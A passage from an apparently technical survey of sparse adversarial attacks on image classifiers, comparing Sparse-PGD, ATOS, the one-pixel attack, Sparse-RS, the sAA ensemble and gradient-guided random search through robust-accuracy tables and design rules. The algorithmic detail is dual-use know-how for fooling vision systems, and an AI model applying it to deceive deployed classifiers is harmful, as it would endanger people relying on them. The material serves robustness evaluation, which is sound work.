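| ℓ2 changes | 56.3 | 22.5 | 9.1 | 8.5 |
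| ℓ1 changes | 65.4 | 39.8 | 17.9 | 18.8 |

On photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, with k = 200 and a network trained against ℓ1 changes, the two versions left 18.6% and 19.0% of images correctly classified, compared with 43.4% for SparseFool and 50.2% for PGD0. On a network where most attacks fail and so run for all their iterations, the projected version took 42 minutes on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, SparseFool took 92 and PGD0 took 750. Croce and Hein had called PGD0 very fast, but they ran it for far fewer iterations.

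Another experiment added the attack's components one at a time, testing each version on a network trained against ℓ1 changes. PGD0 without restarts left a robust accuracy of 49.4%. Splitting the perturbation into values and a binary mask weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy to 58.0%. Adding continuous scores lowered it to 33.9%, and redrawing the scores lowered it further to 18.1%.

### Groups of pixels

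A sticker on a road sign changes a block of adjacent pixels, but a pixel budget counts them the same as scattered ones. A group-sparse attack limits the number of blocks instead. The extended *Sparse-PGD* does this by scoring positions for a template, such as a row, a column or a 3 by 3 patch, and stamping the template at the k positions with the highest scores. Pixels where stamps overlap change only once. The true group count is the smallest number of blocks that covers all the changed pixels. This is hard to compute, so the attack limits the number of stamps, which is never lower than the true count. With fewer than five 3 by 3 patches, the true count was more than 95% of the number of stamps.

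Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, introduced ATOS, which puts the groups into a smooth count:

$$r(\delta)=\sum_{b}\left(1-\exp\left(-\frac{\|\delta_b\|_2^2}{2\rho^2}\right)\right).$$

The sum runs over the groups, $\delta_b$ holds the changes inside group $b$, and the width ρ plays the same role as σ in σ-zero. A group with no changes contributes 0, and a group with large changes contributes almost 1. The function therefore approximates the number of changed features if each group is one feature, or the number of changed pixels if each group is the three channels of a pixel. In the pixel case with ρ = 0.1, changing one channel by 0.3 adds 0.989 to the sum, and changing a second channel of the same pixel by 0.3 adds only 0.011 more.

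Overlapping groups encourage the changes to lie together. If six features lie in a row and every adjacent pair forms a group, changing the third and fourth features touches three groups, while changing the second and fifth touches four. For images, ATOS forms the groups by sliding a square window, which is 4 pixels wide and moves 1 pixel at a time on CIFAR-10, and is 16 pixels wide and moves 2 pixels at a time on ImageNet.

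ATOS minimises the classification loss plus a multiple of $\rho^2 r(\delta)$, with an optional penalty on the largest change. Each iteration takes a gradient step and then clips the image to the box. The gradient of $\rho^2 r$ for a feature is its change $\delta_j$ times a sum of exponentials, one for each group that contains the feature. For a pixel changed by 0.3 in one channel, the exponential is 0.985 at the attack's starting value of ρ = 1.73, so the penalty pulls the change towards zero almost in proportion to its size, as a squared ℓ2 penalty does. At ρ = 0.1 the exponential is 0.011, so the penalty barely shrinks the change.

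ATOS halves ρ after every 200 iterations. By the tenth round ρ is about 0.0034, just under the gap between adjacent levels on the 256-level brightness scale. Rounding the image to those levels then sets the remaining tiny changes to zero. If the attack has failed, ATOS starts again with twice the weight on the loss.

Heshmati and colleagues claim that the iterations converge to a critical point, where the objective has no direction of descent to first order. Their theorem requires three things:

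- The objective must have the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property, which limits how flat it can be around a critical point.
- The iterations must have at least one finite limit point, which the box ensures.
- Each step must lower the objective by enough relative to its length, and the gradient must shrink along with the steps. The proof takes this from the smoothness of $r$ and a small enough step size.

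A critical point need not have few changes, and the theorem covers a fixed objective, whereas ATOS changes ρ every 200 iterations. The theorem also requires the classifier's loss to be smooth, and a ReLU network's loss isn't. The published settings don't always meet the step-size condition either. For pixel groups, the paper's formula allows steps of at most 0.58 when the penalty has weight 1, but the CIFAR-10 experiment used 1.4. The condition is only sufficient, so larger steps may still work, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

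The experiments used a small CIFAR-10 network and 1,000 images each for two ImageNet networks. GSA, an earlier attack from some of the same researchers, starts with a dense perturbation and gradually makes it sparse. These are the untargeted results, given as changed pixels and, in brackets, changed features:

| Network | PGD0 | GSA | ATOS, counting features | ATOS, counting pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
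| CIFAR-10, small network | 7 (21) | 15 (21) | 10 (14) | 6 (18) |
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 393 (1,179) | 503 (548) | 131 (141) | 98 (256) |
| ImageNet, transformer | 170 (509) | 142 (165) | 283 (371) | 211 (605) |

Every attack in the table succeeded on at least 99.9% of images. The pixel version of ATOS took about 0.03 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 to 5.5 seconds on ImageNet. It changed the fewest pixels on the first two networks, and with the hardest target classes it did so on all three. In untargeted attacks on the transformer, PGD0 and GSA both changed fewer pixels than ATOS, although Heshmati and colleagues describe ATOS's pixel counts as consistently the lowest.

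For blocks, the measure was the number of 8 by 8 windows containing a changed pixel. ATOS touched fewer windows than GSE, the strongest earlier group attack, in all six comparisons, but changed fewer pixels in only three. On the transformer, ATOS touched 860 windows to GSE's 1,107 but changed 860 pixels to GSE's 374. Clustering changes more tightly can therefore require changing more pixels, so an attacker limited by area and one limited by pixel count would choose different attacks.

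### Why a smallest-change attack can look weak at a fixed budget

Suppose an attack fools a network on every image, with a median of 12 changed pixels. Its success rate at k = 10 is below 50%, even if many of the remaining images have a 10-pixel solution that it didn't search for. SparseFool's median was 12 pixels on one CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested. Discarding the extra pixels doesn't help much, because the attack chose the other pixels to work together with them. Zhong and colleagues report that the performance of SparseFool and GreedyFool drops drastically when they cut the perturbations to the budget.

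The two tasks also call for different searches. A smallest-change attack changes as many pixels as it needs to cross the decision boundary and then tries to undo some of those changes, so it may reach 23 pixels and struggle to go lower. A fixed-budget attack with k = 20 never changes more than 20 pixels. It can change all 20 at full strength and stop at the first success, without spending iterations on making the perturbation smaller.

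It also matters whether a method counts features or pixels. In the ATOS experiment on CIFAR-10, the version that counted features changed 14 features in 10 pixels, and the version that counted pixels changed 18 features in 6 pixels. With a budget of 8 pixels, the first result would count as a failure even though it changed fewer features. σ-zero also counts features, so it can exceed a pixel budget in the same way.

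Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with PGD0, both versions of Sparse-PGD and a random search under a budget on the number of changed features. They stopped σ-zero as soon as it met the budget and allowed every gradient attack 1,000 iterations. σ-zero beat all the others in 17 of 18 configurations. On the robust ImageNet transformer, with a budget of 100 features, it succeeded on 78.8% of images, compared with 66.3% for the better version of Sparse-PGD. The exception was a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ1 changes, where Sparse-PGD led by at most two points.

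With pixel budgets the order reverses. In the CIFAR-10 comparison at k = 20 from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, PGD0 and σ-zero each failed to fool the classifier on 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images as sAA did. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the two comparisons used different units, numbers of iterations and opposing attacks. The mismatch between tasks can't fully explain the results, since PGD0 was built for a fixed pixel budget and also did badly.

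A single run of a smallest-change attack gives its success rate at every budget, while PGD0 and Sparse-PGD need a separate run for each k. Someone drawing a whole robustness curve might reasonably start with σ-zero or the pixel version of ATOS, then use a fixed-budget attack at the few values of k that matter most.

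## Random search, and how far the gradient can be trusted to choose pixels

Random search needs no gradient. It makes a random change to the image, runs the classifier, and keeps the change if the scores move toward misclassification. Limiting the number of changed pixels is easy because the attack only tries images within the limit. For small pixel budgets, random search is about as strong as the best gradient attacks, so it is unclear what the gradient adds.

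### The one-pixel attack

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) uses differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate solutions by combining them. Each candidate specifies a pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The attack starts with 400 random candidates and makes 400 children in each generation. To make each child, it picks three candidates at random and adds half the difference between two of them to the third. If their positions are (10, 12), (20, 6) and (14, 8), the child lands at (10, 12) + ½(6, −2) = (13, 11). The colours combine in the same way.

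A child replaces its parent only if it does better, for instance by raising the probability of the target class. The steps are large while the candidates are spread out and shrink as the candidates gather around a good pixel. Su and colleagues print the formula with a sum in place of the difference. This is presumably a misprint, because a sum would push many children off the image. A run lasts at most 100 generations, or about 40,000 queries to the classifier.

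These are the untargeted success rates on three CIFAR-10 networks:

| Test images and method | All-convolutional network | Network in Network | VGG16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaggle version, evolution | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
| Kaggle version, random pixels | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% |
| Original test set, evolution | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |

The best-known success rates come from the Kaggle version of the test set, which contains blurred and rotated images and images with stray bad pixels. That experiment also included images the network misclassified, and treated the network's prediction as the true class. On the original test set, with only correctly classified images, the average success rate was about 30%. The 70.97% that Yuan and colleagues quote is close to the Kaggle average of 68.36%, so it presumably describes the same easier conditions. On ImageNet, changing one pixel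 fooled an AlexNet on 16.04% of 150 photographs.

It is hard to tell how much the evolution helped, because Su and colleagues give the random method's budget as 100 tries per image in one place and 80,000 evaluations in another. If it was 100, some of evolution's lead came from having many more tries. CIFAR-10 images are also small enough to search every pixel. Trying all eight extreme colours on each of the 1,024 pixels takes 8,192 queries, fewer than the 12,400 to 20,000 that evolution used on average, though it would miss pixels that work only with an intermediate colour.

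Later attacks did much better with the same number of pixels. *Pixle* (2022) reran the evolutionary attack with five pixels and about 5,100 queries, and the attack succeeded on 64.7% of images for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and 47.7% for an ImageNet ResNet-50. With five pixels and 10,000 queries, Sparse-RS left only 6.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly classified on a similar undefended network. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) calls for common benchmarks and notes that none of the 32 studies it reviewed measured whether dividing an image into patches protects a vision transformer.

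### Sparse-RS

Sparse-RS replaces the population with a single candidate that always changes exactly k pixels:

1. Pick k pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour, with every channel at 0 or 1.
2. Restore a few of these pixels, also chosen at random, and give random extreme colours to the same number of unchanged pixels.
3. Run the classifier. If the margin has fallen, keep the new image, and otherwise go back to the old one.
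4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the margin is negative or the queries run out.

The search swaps fewer pixels as the run goes on, much as a gradient method reduces its step size. With the original settings for k = 50 and 10,000 queries, it swaps seven or eight pixels at first, four from query 50, and one from query 4,000.

*Sparse-RS* includes an analysis for a linear classifier with $d$ yes-or-no features. If each step swaps one feature, the expected number of queries needed to find k features among the $m$ most useful ones is

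$$k(d-k)\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{1}{(k-i)(m-i)} \;<\; k(d-k)\,\frac{\ln k+2}{m-k}.$$

Measuring every feature's weight separately would take about $d$ queries. At k = 50, the bound drops below $d$ once $m$ reaches about 350. Random search therefore needs fewer queries if any 50 of the best 350 features will do, but more if the attacker needs exactly the best 50.

The original experiments attacked two undefended ImageNet networks at k = 50. The figures are the share of all test images that the network misclassified after the attack:

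| Attack | Gradients | VGG | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse-RS | none | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| PGD0 | exact | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| CornerSearch | none | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| PGD0 | estimated from queries | 61.4% | 51.8% |
| JSMA, adapted | estimated from queries | 49.6% | 44.8% |
| JSMA, adapted | exact | 42.6% | 39.6% |

Sparse-RS needed a median of 88 queries on VGG and 150 on ResNet-50. CornerSearch used up to 600,000 queries, so the *Sparse-RS* paper tested it on only 100 images.

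Sparse-RS also works on inputs other than images. In a test on an Android malware detector with 545,333 yes-or-no features, the attacker could only add features, and only of kinds that leave the app working. With 80 or 160 additions allowed, Sparse-RS fooled the detector with far fewer queries than versions of JSMA and PGD0 that estimate the gradient.

Random search also helps when gradients exist but are impractical to compute, as in the robust MNIST models of Schott and colleagues, which run an optimisation for every prediction. At k = 12, earlier black-box attacks left about 70% of the images correctly classified on both models. Sparse-RS left 45% on one and 49% on the other.

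In 2020, Sparse-RS beat every white-box attack in the pixel-based comparisons. Sparse-PGD has since beaten it on many networks, but not all.

### Gradient masking and the three-attack ensemble

Gradient masking means that a classifier has adversarial examples but its gradients are of little use for finding them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes several causes, including operations without a usable derivative, numerical instability, and randomness in the network or its input. Defensive distillation, for example, masked gradients by making the softmax derivatives round to zero. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) calls masking one of the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and later fails.

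A standard warning sign is a gradient-free attack that beats a gradient-based one. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists the opposite result among the properties of unmasked gradients, since an attacker with more information should do better. By this test, masking looks widespread among sparse attacks. *Sparse-PGD* gives these robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at k = 20:

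| Network trained against | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ∞ changes | 6.1 | 9.0 | 15.6 | 5.3 |
| ℓ2 changes | 10.5 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| ℓ1 changes | 25.0 | 17.9 | 18.8 | 16.9 |
| sparse changes | 61.8 | 84.6 | 81.7 | 61.7 |

Each of the three attacks is the strongest in some cases, so none is reliable alone. Zhong and Liu therefore combined them into sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), which needs no tuning and counts an image as broken if any of the three breaks it. The two Sparse-PGD versions run first, then Sparse-RS, and each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

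Each attack runs for up to 10,000 iterations. If a backward pass through the network counts as two forward passes, an iteration of Sparse-PGD takes three passes and a query of Sparse-RS takes one. An image that withstands both versions of Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS therefore uses 70,000 passes. On the network trained against sparse changes, sAA took 148 minutes for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on one GPU. Images that the first attack breaks need far fewer passes, so the ensemble takes longest on robust networks.

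### Why keeping only improvements matters

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, from November 2026, examines why sAA needs three attacks and whether one could replace them. It treats every attack with a pixel budget as a local search, in which a proposal rule generates a new set of pixels and values and an acceptance rule determines whether the search moves there. Sparse-PGD uses the gradient to make proposals and accepts every step, while Sparse-RS makes random proposals and accepts only improvements (greedy acceptance).

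The first result concerns proposals based on the gradient. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the margin for pixel $i$, which has $C$ colour channels, and let $v$ be the change to that pixel. The first-order prediction of the change in margin is $\langle g_i, v\rangle$, the sum over channels of derivative times change. If the pixel's gradient changes by at most λ times the distance moved, the true change $\Delta m$ satisfies

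$$|\Delta m - \langle g_i, v\rangle| \le \frac{\lambda C}{2}.$$

To prove this, we follow the margin along the straight line from the old colour to the new one. A fraction $t$ of the way along, the gradient has changed by at most $\lambda t\|v\|$, so the prediction's error grows at a rate of at most $\lambda t\|v\|^2$. Integrating over the line bounds the total error by $\lambda\|v\|^2/2$, and $\|v\|^2$ is at most $C$ because each of the $C$ channels changes by at most 1.

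When an attack moves each channel by only 8/255, the error bound for each pixel is about a thousand times smaller than for a full change, because the bound grows with the square of the change. With a full change, the prediction can have the wrong sign. Suppose that raising a black pixel by $t$ changes the margin by $-3t + 4t^2$. The derivative at $t = 0$ is −3, so the prediction for $t = 1$ is a fall of 3, but the margin actually rises by 1. Here λ is 8, and the error of 4 equals the bound. If a dense attack raised the same pixel by 0.03, the margin would fall, as the derivative predicts.

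The second result compares the two acceptance rules when the gradient is useless. In a simple model, 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful, each helpful pixel lowers the margin by the same amount, and the attack succeeds once its 20 changed pixels include 10 helpful ones. A random set of 20 contains about one helpful pixel.

An attack that accepts every step and gets no information from the gradient is drawing sets blindly. The chance that any one set succeeds is at most

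$$\binom{20}{10}\left(\frac{50}{1024}\right)^{10} \approx 1.4\times10^{-8},$$

so the attack needs on the order of 7 × 10⁷ steps. A greedy search with equally blind proposals keeps each helpful pixel that it finds. When the set already contains $j$ of them, a random swap improves it with probability

$$\frac{20-j}{20}\cdot\frac{50-j}{1004}.$$

The first helpful pixel takes about 20 steps to find and the tenth about 45. The whole search takes about 300.

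The model favours greedy search because it assumes that every helpful pixel helps immediately, on its own. If two pixels work only together, swapping one pixel at a time won't find them. The model is also a worst case for Sparse-PGD, since gradients usually carry some information. But it explains why Sparse-RS can work on a network whose gradient is useless, and why Sparse-PGD can fail there even with 10,000 iterations.

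### What the gradient predicted

Since λ is unknown for a real network, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measures directly how good the predictions are. The experiment ran a search on held-out images, stopped it before steps 100 and 1,000, and took 64 images per network that the search had not yet broken. For each of these it computed the true effect of adding every possible pixel and of removing every changed one, and compared these effects with two scores:

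- The add score is the predicted fall in the margin if an unchanged pixel takes its best extreme colour. It multiplies each channel's derivative by its room to move.
- The drop score is $-\langle g_j, v_j\rangle$, the predicted contribution of a pixel that the attack has already changed.

The table gives the rank correlation of each score with the truth before step 1,000, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means a ranking unrelated to the truth. The last column shows how often the gradient's sign picked the best of the eight extreme colours, which a random guess would do 12.5% of the time.

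| Networks | Adding a pixel | Removing a pixel | Best colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.00 | 0.14 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against dense changes (nine) | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 | 26% to 36% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse changes (two) | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.15 and −0.14 | 13% and 11% |
| ImageNet, undefended | −0.17 | 0.43 | 21% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained (four) | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 | 15% to 23% |

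On the robust ImageNet networks, the gradient is nearly useless for choosing pixels to add but quite good for choosing pixels to remove. One likely reason is that the changed pixels have already passed a test against the true loss, while the 50,126 unchanged ones include many whose steep derivatives hold only for tiny changes. The error bound doesn't explain the difference, because it is the same for adding and removing. On two of these networks, the top 0.1% of candidates were predicted to lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but adding them raised it by 0.02 on one network and 0.05 on the other.

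A win for random search, the usual test for gradient masking, is weaker evidence of masking under a pixel budget than it is for dense attacks. *Sparse-PGD* attributes the wins of Sparse-RS to masking, which it traces to the non-convex set of allowed perturbations. This fits the two networks trained against sparse changes, where the gradient's rankings are slightly worse than random. But Sparse-RS also beats Sparse-PGD on four networks trained against ℓ∞ changes, where the add score correlates with the truth at 0.22 to 0.28. Gradient-guided proposals improved the margin on those four networks more than twice as often as Sparse-RS's random swaps did, so the gradient was informative and Sparse-PGD used it badly.

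Zhong and colleagues found separate evidence that positions are harder to choose than values. When they trained a network against single-step Sparse-PGD, sAA fooled it on every test image, whereas training with 20 steps had given a robust accuracy of 36.2%. To check whether the single-step changes were too large, they scaled them down by various amounts. Accuracy never fell below 69%, so the attack had chosen the wrong pixels. With the changes at full size, accuracy was 90.4%, higher than the 77.5% on unaltered images, so the network had apparently learnt to recognise the attack's changes.

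### Five rules and one attack

The measurements lead to five design rules, which together make up gradient-guided random search (GRS):

1. **Accept a step only if the true loss improves.** Predicted and actual changes in margin correlated at 0.28 at best, and often negatively. Checking the true loss takes one forward pass, which the attack needs anyway.
2. **Follow the add ranking loosely.** GRS standardises the scores to mean 0 and variance 1 and draws a pixel with score $z$ with probability proportional to $e^{z/T}$. A high temperature $T$ makes the draw nearly uniform, and a low one nearly always picks the top pixel. For adding, $T$ is 4.
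3. **Follow the drop ranking closely.** Here $T$ is 1. On the robust ImageNet networks, the pixel removed at this temperature cost 35% to 37% less margin than a random one, compared with 13% to 14% less at $T = 4$.
4. **Set a new pixel's colour by the sign of the gradient, then leave it.** Choosing the colour takes only three signs, while choosing the position means ranking every pixel in the image. Later steps that adjusted the colours didn't make the attack stronger.
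5. **Don't propose the same pixel twice before a step succeeds.** The gradient stays the same until the image changes, so without this ban the search keeps returning to the same few candidates.

The second rule limits the damage from a bad gradient. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and the helpful moves score one standard deviation below average. A proposal is then guaranteed to succeed at least 75% as often as a random one at $T = 4$, but only 22% as often at $T = 1$.

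Real scores can have much heavier tails. On the three robust convolutional ImageNet networks, a temperature of 2 effectively leaves a choice between two pixels. In a trial on two of them, adding pixels at $T = 1$ left 13.0% and 11.0% of images unbroken, compared with 7.4% and 7.8% at $T = 4$. On most networks, a lower temperature makes any single step more likely to succeed, but over a whole run it spends too many steps on the same top-ranked pixels.

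GRS starts from k random pixels. Each step swaps some of them by these rules, runs the network forward and backward once, and keeps the new image only if its margin is lower. The number of pixels swapped starts at 80% of k and halves at fixed points in the run. A step takes three passes, as in Sparse-PGD, so 10,000 steps use 3 units of computation, compared with up to 7 for sAA.

### How GRS compares with the ensemble

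The main comparison has 18 settings, 13 on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet at k = 50. On 17 of them GRS matched or beat the best single member of sAA and was either stronger than the full ensemble or within one point of it. It was significantly stronger than sAA on eight. These are the robust accuracies in seven of the settings:

| Network | k | Sparse-PGD, better run | Sparse-RS | sAA | GRS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
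| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ changes | 20 | 9.1 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ2 changes | 20 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse changes | 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, robust convolutional | 50 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| ImageNet, robust transformer | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

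In the third row, the exception among the 18, sAA broke 50 images that GRS missed, and GRS broke 15 that sAA missed. Giving an earlier version of GRS 23,000 steps, about as much computation as sAA uses, only narrowed the gap to 5.6% for GRS against 4.7% for sAA. GRS also did worse than sAA on the undefended ImageNet network at k = 100, with 0.9% against 0.3%, and on the same network at k = 50 with one of three random seeds.

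The two methods often fail on different images. Over all the CIFAR-10 settings, GRS broke 455 images that sAA missed, and sAA broke 263 that GRS missed. Since measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, someone who wants the tightest estimate should still run both. On the network in the fourth row, running both gives a measured robust accuracy of 56.3%.

The saving in computing time was larger than the units suggest. GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, while the members of sAA took 527 to 699, partly because the official Sparse-RS code is slow. But these timings come from running each member on every image. sAA normally skips images it has already broken, so the saving would be smaller on a weak network.

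The table shows how robust accuracy changes, in percentage points, when parts of the attack are removed. A positive number means a weaker attack. The last three rows start from the earlier version of GRS, which is equally strong on CIFAR-10.

| Change to the attack | CIFAR-10, five settings | ImageNet, five networks at k = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept every step | +11.5 to +29.2 | +9.1 to +24.0 |
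| Allow repeated proposals | −0.3 to +4.0 | −0.1 to +2.0 |
| Random colours | +0.9 to +2.5 | not tested |
| Random choice of pixels | +0.5 to +1.3 | not tested |
| No use of the gradient | +1.3 to +5.9 | not tested |

Greedy acceptance matters far more than the gradient. The first row probably exaggerates how much greedy acceptance matters, because the other rules suit a search that can reject bad steps. On one CIFAR-10 network, GRS without greedy acceptance left 26.1% of images unbroken, while Sparse-PGD, which also accepts every step, left 9.4%.

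The measurements don't explain why GRS beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points on the network in the fourth row, which was trained against sparse changes. On that network, the add and drop scores correlate negatively with the true values, and the colour choice is no better than chance. Yet removing the guided choice of pixels, the colour rule or the ban on repeats weakened GRS. The measurements cover single moves at two moments in the search, so they may miss how moves combine or what happens in later steps.

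### What this means for saliency methods

JSMA and its successors assume that derivatives predict the effects of full-size changes, that the effects of separate changes add up, and that no early choice needs to be undone. The measurements support the second assumption, since on every network the effect of a swap had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the sum of the effects of its two halves.

These results weaken the first premise most at the top of the ranking, where saliency methods rely on it. JSMA always takes the top-ranked pair of features, which corresponds to a temperature near zero, and on robust ImageNet networks the top of the ranking is the least reliable part. Undefended networks are no better, with add correlations of 0.00 on CIFAR-10 and −0.17 on ImageNet. However, these figures come from images that had survived up to 1,000 steps of attack. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network,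 gradient-based proposals had a larger advantage before step 100 than before step 1,000, so the ranking may be more useful for the first few pixels, which are all a saliency method needs on an easy image.

The results for the adapted JSMA in the *Sparse-RS* experiments are consistent with this. The adapted attack follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss, and changes one pixel at a time without revising its choices. At k = 50 it fooled the two ImageNet networks on about 40% of images, compared with more than 95% for Sparse-RS. It did worse with exact gradients than with rough estimates from queries. The version with estimates tried a new set of pixels every ten queries, so it could recover from a bad ranking, while the exact version had only one attempt.

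Using derivatives to choose which pixels to remove has better support. The drop score is the same quantity that Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack uses to choose which pixel to freeze, and it ranked pixels well on all five ImageNet networks. The evidence is weaker on CIFAR-10, where the correlation was below 0.2 on four of the ten networks not trained against sparse changes.

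## How attack success grows with the number of pixels allowed

Robust accuracy equals the network's accuracy on unaltered images when the pixel budget k is 0, and never rises as k grows.

Robust accuracy at k pixels is the share of images that the network classifies correctly however k or fewer pixels are changed. Nobody can compute the whole curve of robust accuracy against k exactly for a large network. Attacks give only an upper bound, because a stronger attack might break more images. Certificates give a lower bound, because each one proves that no change to k or fewer pixels can alter the network's answer on a particular image.

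### The curve as attacks measure it

The most recent upper bounds on robust accuracy come from GRS, the gradient-guided random search in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*. These are percentages for four CIFAR-10 networks, the last of which, sAT, was adversarially trained against sparse changes.

| k | Share of pixels | Undefended | Trained against ℓ∞ changes | Trained against ℓ2 changes | sAT |
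| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.3% | 21.8 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 0.5% | 6.0 | 45.2 | 59.6 | 71.2 |
| 8 | 0.8% | 0.7 | – | – | – |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1 | 22.5 | 32.1 | 57.3 |
| 15 | 1.5% | – | 9.5 | 14.3 | 45.9 |
| 20 | 2.0% | – | 4.6 | 6.4 | 34.8 |
| 30 | 2.9% | – | 0.4 | 0.5 | 19.7 |

The row for k = 20 and the undefended network's figures at k = 5 and k = 10 are from GRS. The other figures are from its earlier version, which is equally strong on CIFAR-10.

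Changing three pixels is enough to fool the undefended network on most images. For the networks trained against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations, every five additional pixels roughly halve the share of images still classified correctly, up to k = 20 pixels. For the sAT network, five additional pixels fool it on only about a fifth to a quarter of the remaining images.

The ImageNet networks in the same experiments take images of 50,176 pixels:

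| Network | k = 20 (0.04%) | k = 50 (0.10%) | k = 100 (0.20%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, undefended | 17.2 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-18, trained against ℓ∞ changes | 10.5 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-50, same training | 20.3 | 7.7 | 3.0 |
| ResNet-50, faster training | 16.9 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| XCiT transformer, trained against ℓ∞ changes | 44.6 | 26.4 | 14.5 |

Training against ℓ∞ changes did little to protect the three convolutional networks here, and at k = 20 two of them were less robust than the undefended network. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of training raised robust accuracy at k = 10 from almost zero to 22.5%.

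### What moves the curve

The effect of a pixel budget depends on the dataset, and the two tables rank the datasets differently depending on whether the budget is a number of pixels or a share of the image. By number, the undefended ImageNet network is harder to attack, keeping 17.2% accuracy at 20 pixels while the CIFAR-10 network keeps 0.1% at 10. By share, it is much easier to attack, keeping 3.3% when 0.1% of the pixels change, while the CIFAR-10 network keeps 21.8% when 0.3% change. One likely reason is that ImageNet has a thousand classes, many of them similar, so an untargeted attacker usually has a wrong class close by. Results on traffic signs are consistent with this. Zhong and colleagues allowed 600 pixels, or 1.2% of the image, against an undefended sign classifier, and the random search Sparse-RS still failed on 18.0% of images, while the gradient attack Sparse-PGD failed on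 0.3%.

The effect of architecture is hard to isolate. At k = 50, the XCiT transformer keeps more than three times as much accuracy as any of the convolutional networks, but its training recipe also differed. The attacks may also work less well on XCiT. 26.4% of images withstand GRS and 28.4% withstand the ensemble sAA, but only 23.4% withstand both, so each attack misses perturbations that the other finds. ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 are easier to compare because they were trained the same way. The larger ResNet-50 keeps about twice as much accuracy at every budget, though part of its lead presumably comes from classifying more unaltered images correctly.

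All of these attacks are untargeted. A targeted success is also an untargeted one, so a targeted attack needs at least as many pixels, and it can need far more. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's removal attack changed over a hundred times as many pixels to reach the hardest target classes as it did when any wrong class counted as success.

More computation lowers the measured robust accuracy, mostly on networks that resist well. Running the earlier version of GRS for 23,000 steps instead of 10,000 cut the robust accuracy of sTRADES, another network trained on sparse changes, from 58.0% to 55.3%. On the network trained against ℓ∞ changes, the drop was only from 4.3% to 3.6%. Two runs of 10,000 steps from different random starts used slightly less computation than the single long run and beat it on 9 of 13 CIFAR-10 settings. A search that has settled on a poor set of pixels evidently gains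 more from a fresh start than from extra steps. The amount of computation also affects which attack looks stronger. Zhong and colleagues found Sparse-PGD far ahead of Sparse-RS below about 1,000 iterations, but Sparse-RS was still improving at 10,000.

An attack needs more pixels if it can change each one only slightly. For a linear classifier whose features can all move by 1, a cap of 10 brightness levels out of 255 makes each pixel's contribution about 25 times smaller, so the attack needs at least about 25 times as many pixels. Real networks seem to behave roughly like this. On ImageNet, Dong and colleagues' GreedyFool needed tens of pixels without a cap and hundreds with this one. The GRS figures are for attacks without a cap, so they don't apply to attacks that must also keep each change small.

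### Training on sparse changes

Adversarial training against dense changes offers little protection at k = 20 on CIFAR-10. GRS left between 3.1% and 11.8% of images unbroken on the nine networks trained this way. Zhong and colleagues compared several kinds of training on the whole test set, again at k = 20:

| Trained against | Unaltered images | Sparse-PGD, better run | sAA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
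| Nothing | 93.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ changes (four networks) | 84.6 to 92.4 | 9.0 to 9.9 | 5.3 to 6.7 |
| ℓ2 changes (four networks) | 89.8 to 95.2 | 5.8 to 15.8 | 4.9 to 14.1 |
| ℓ1 changes (two networks) | 76.2 and 80.7 | 18.1 and 17.9 | 16.8 and 16.9 |
| Sparse changes from PGD0 | 77.5 | 9.9 | 2.4 |
| Sparse changes from Sparse-PGD (sAT) | 84.5 | 75.3 | 36.2 |
| The same with a trade-off loss (sTRADES) | 89.8 | 81.7 | 61.7 |

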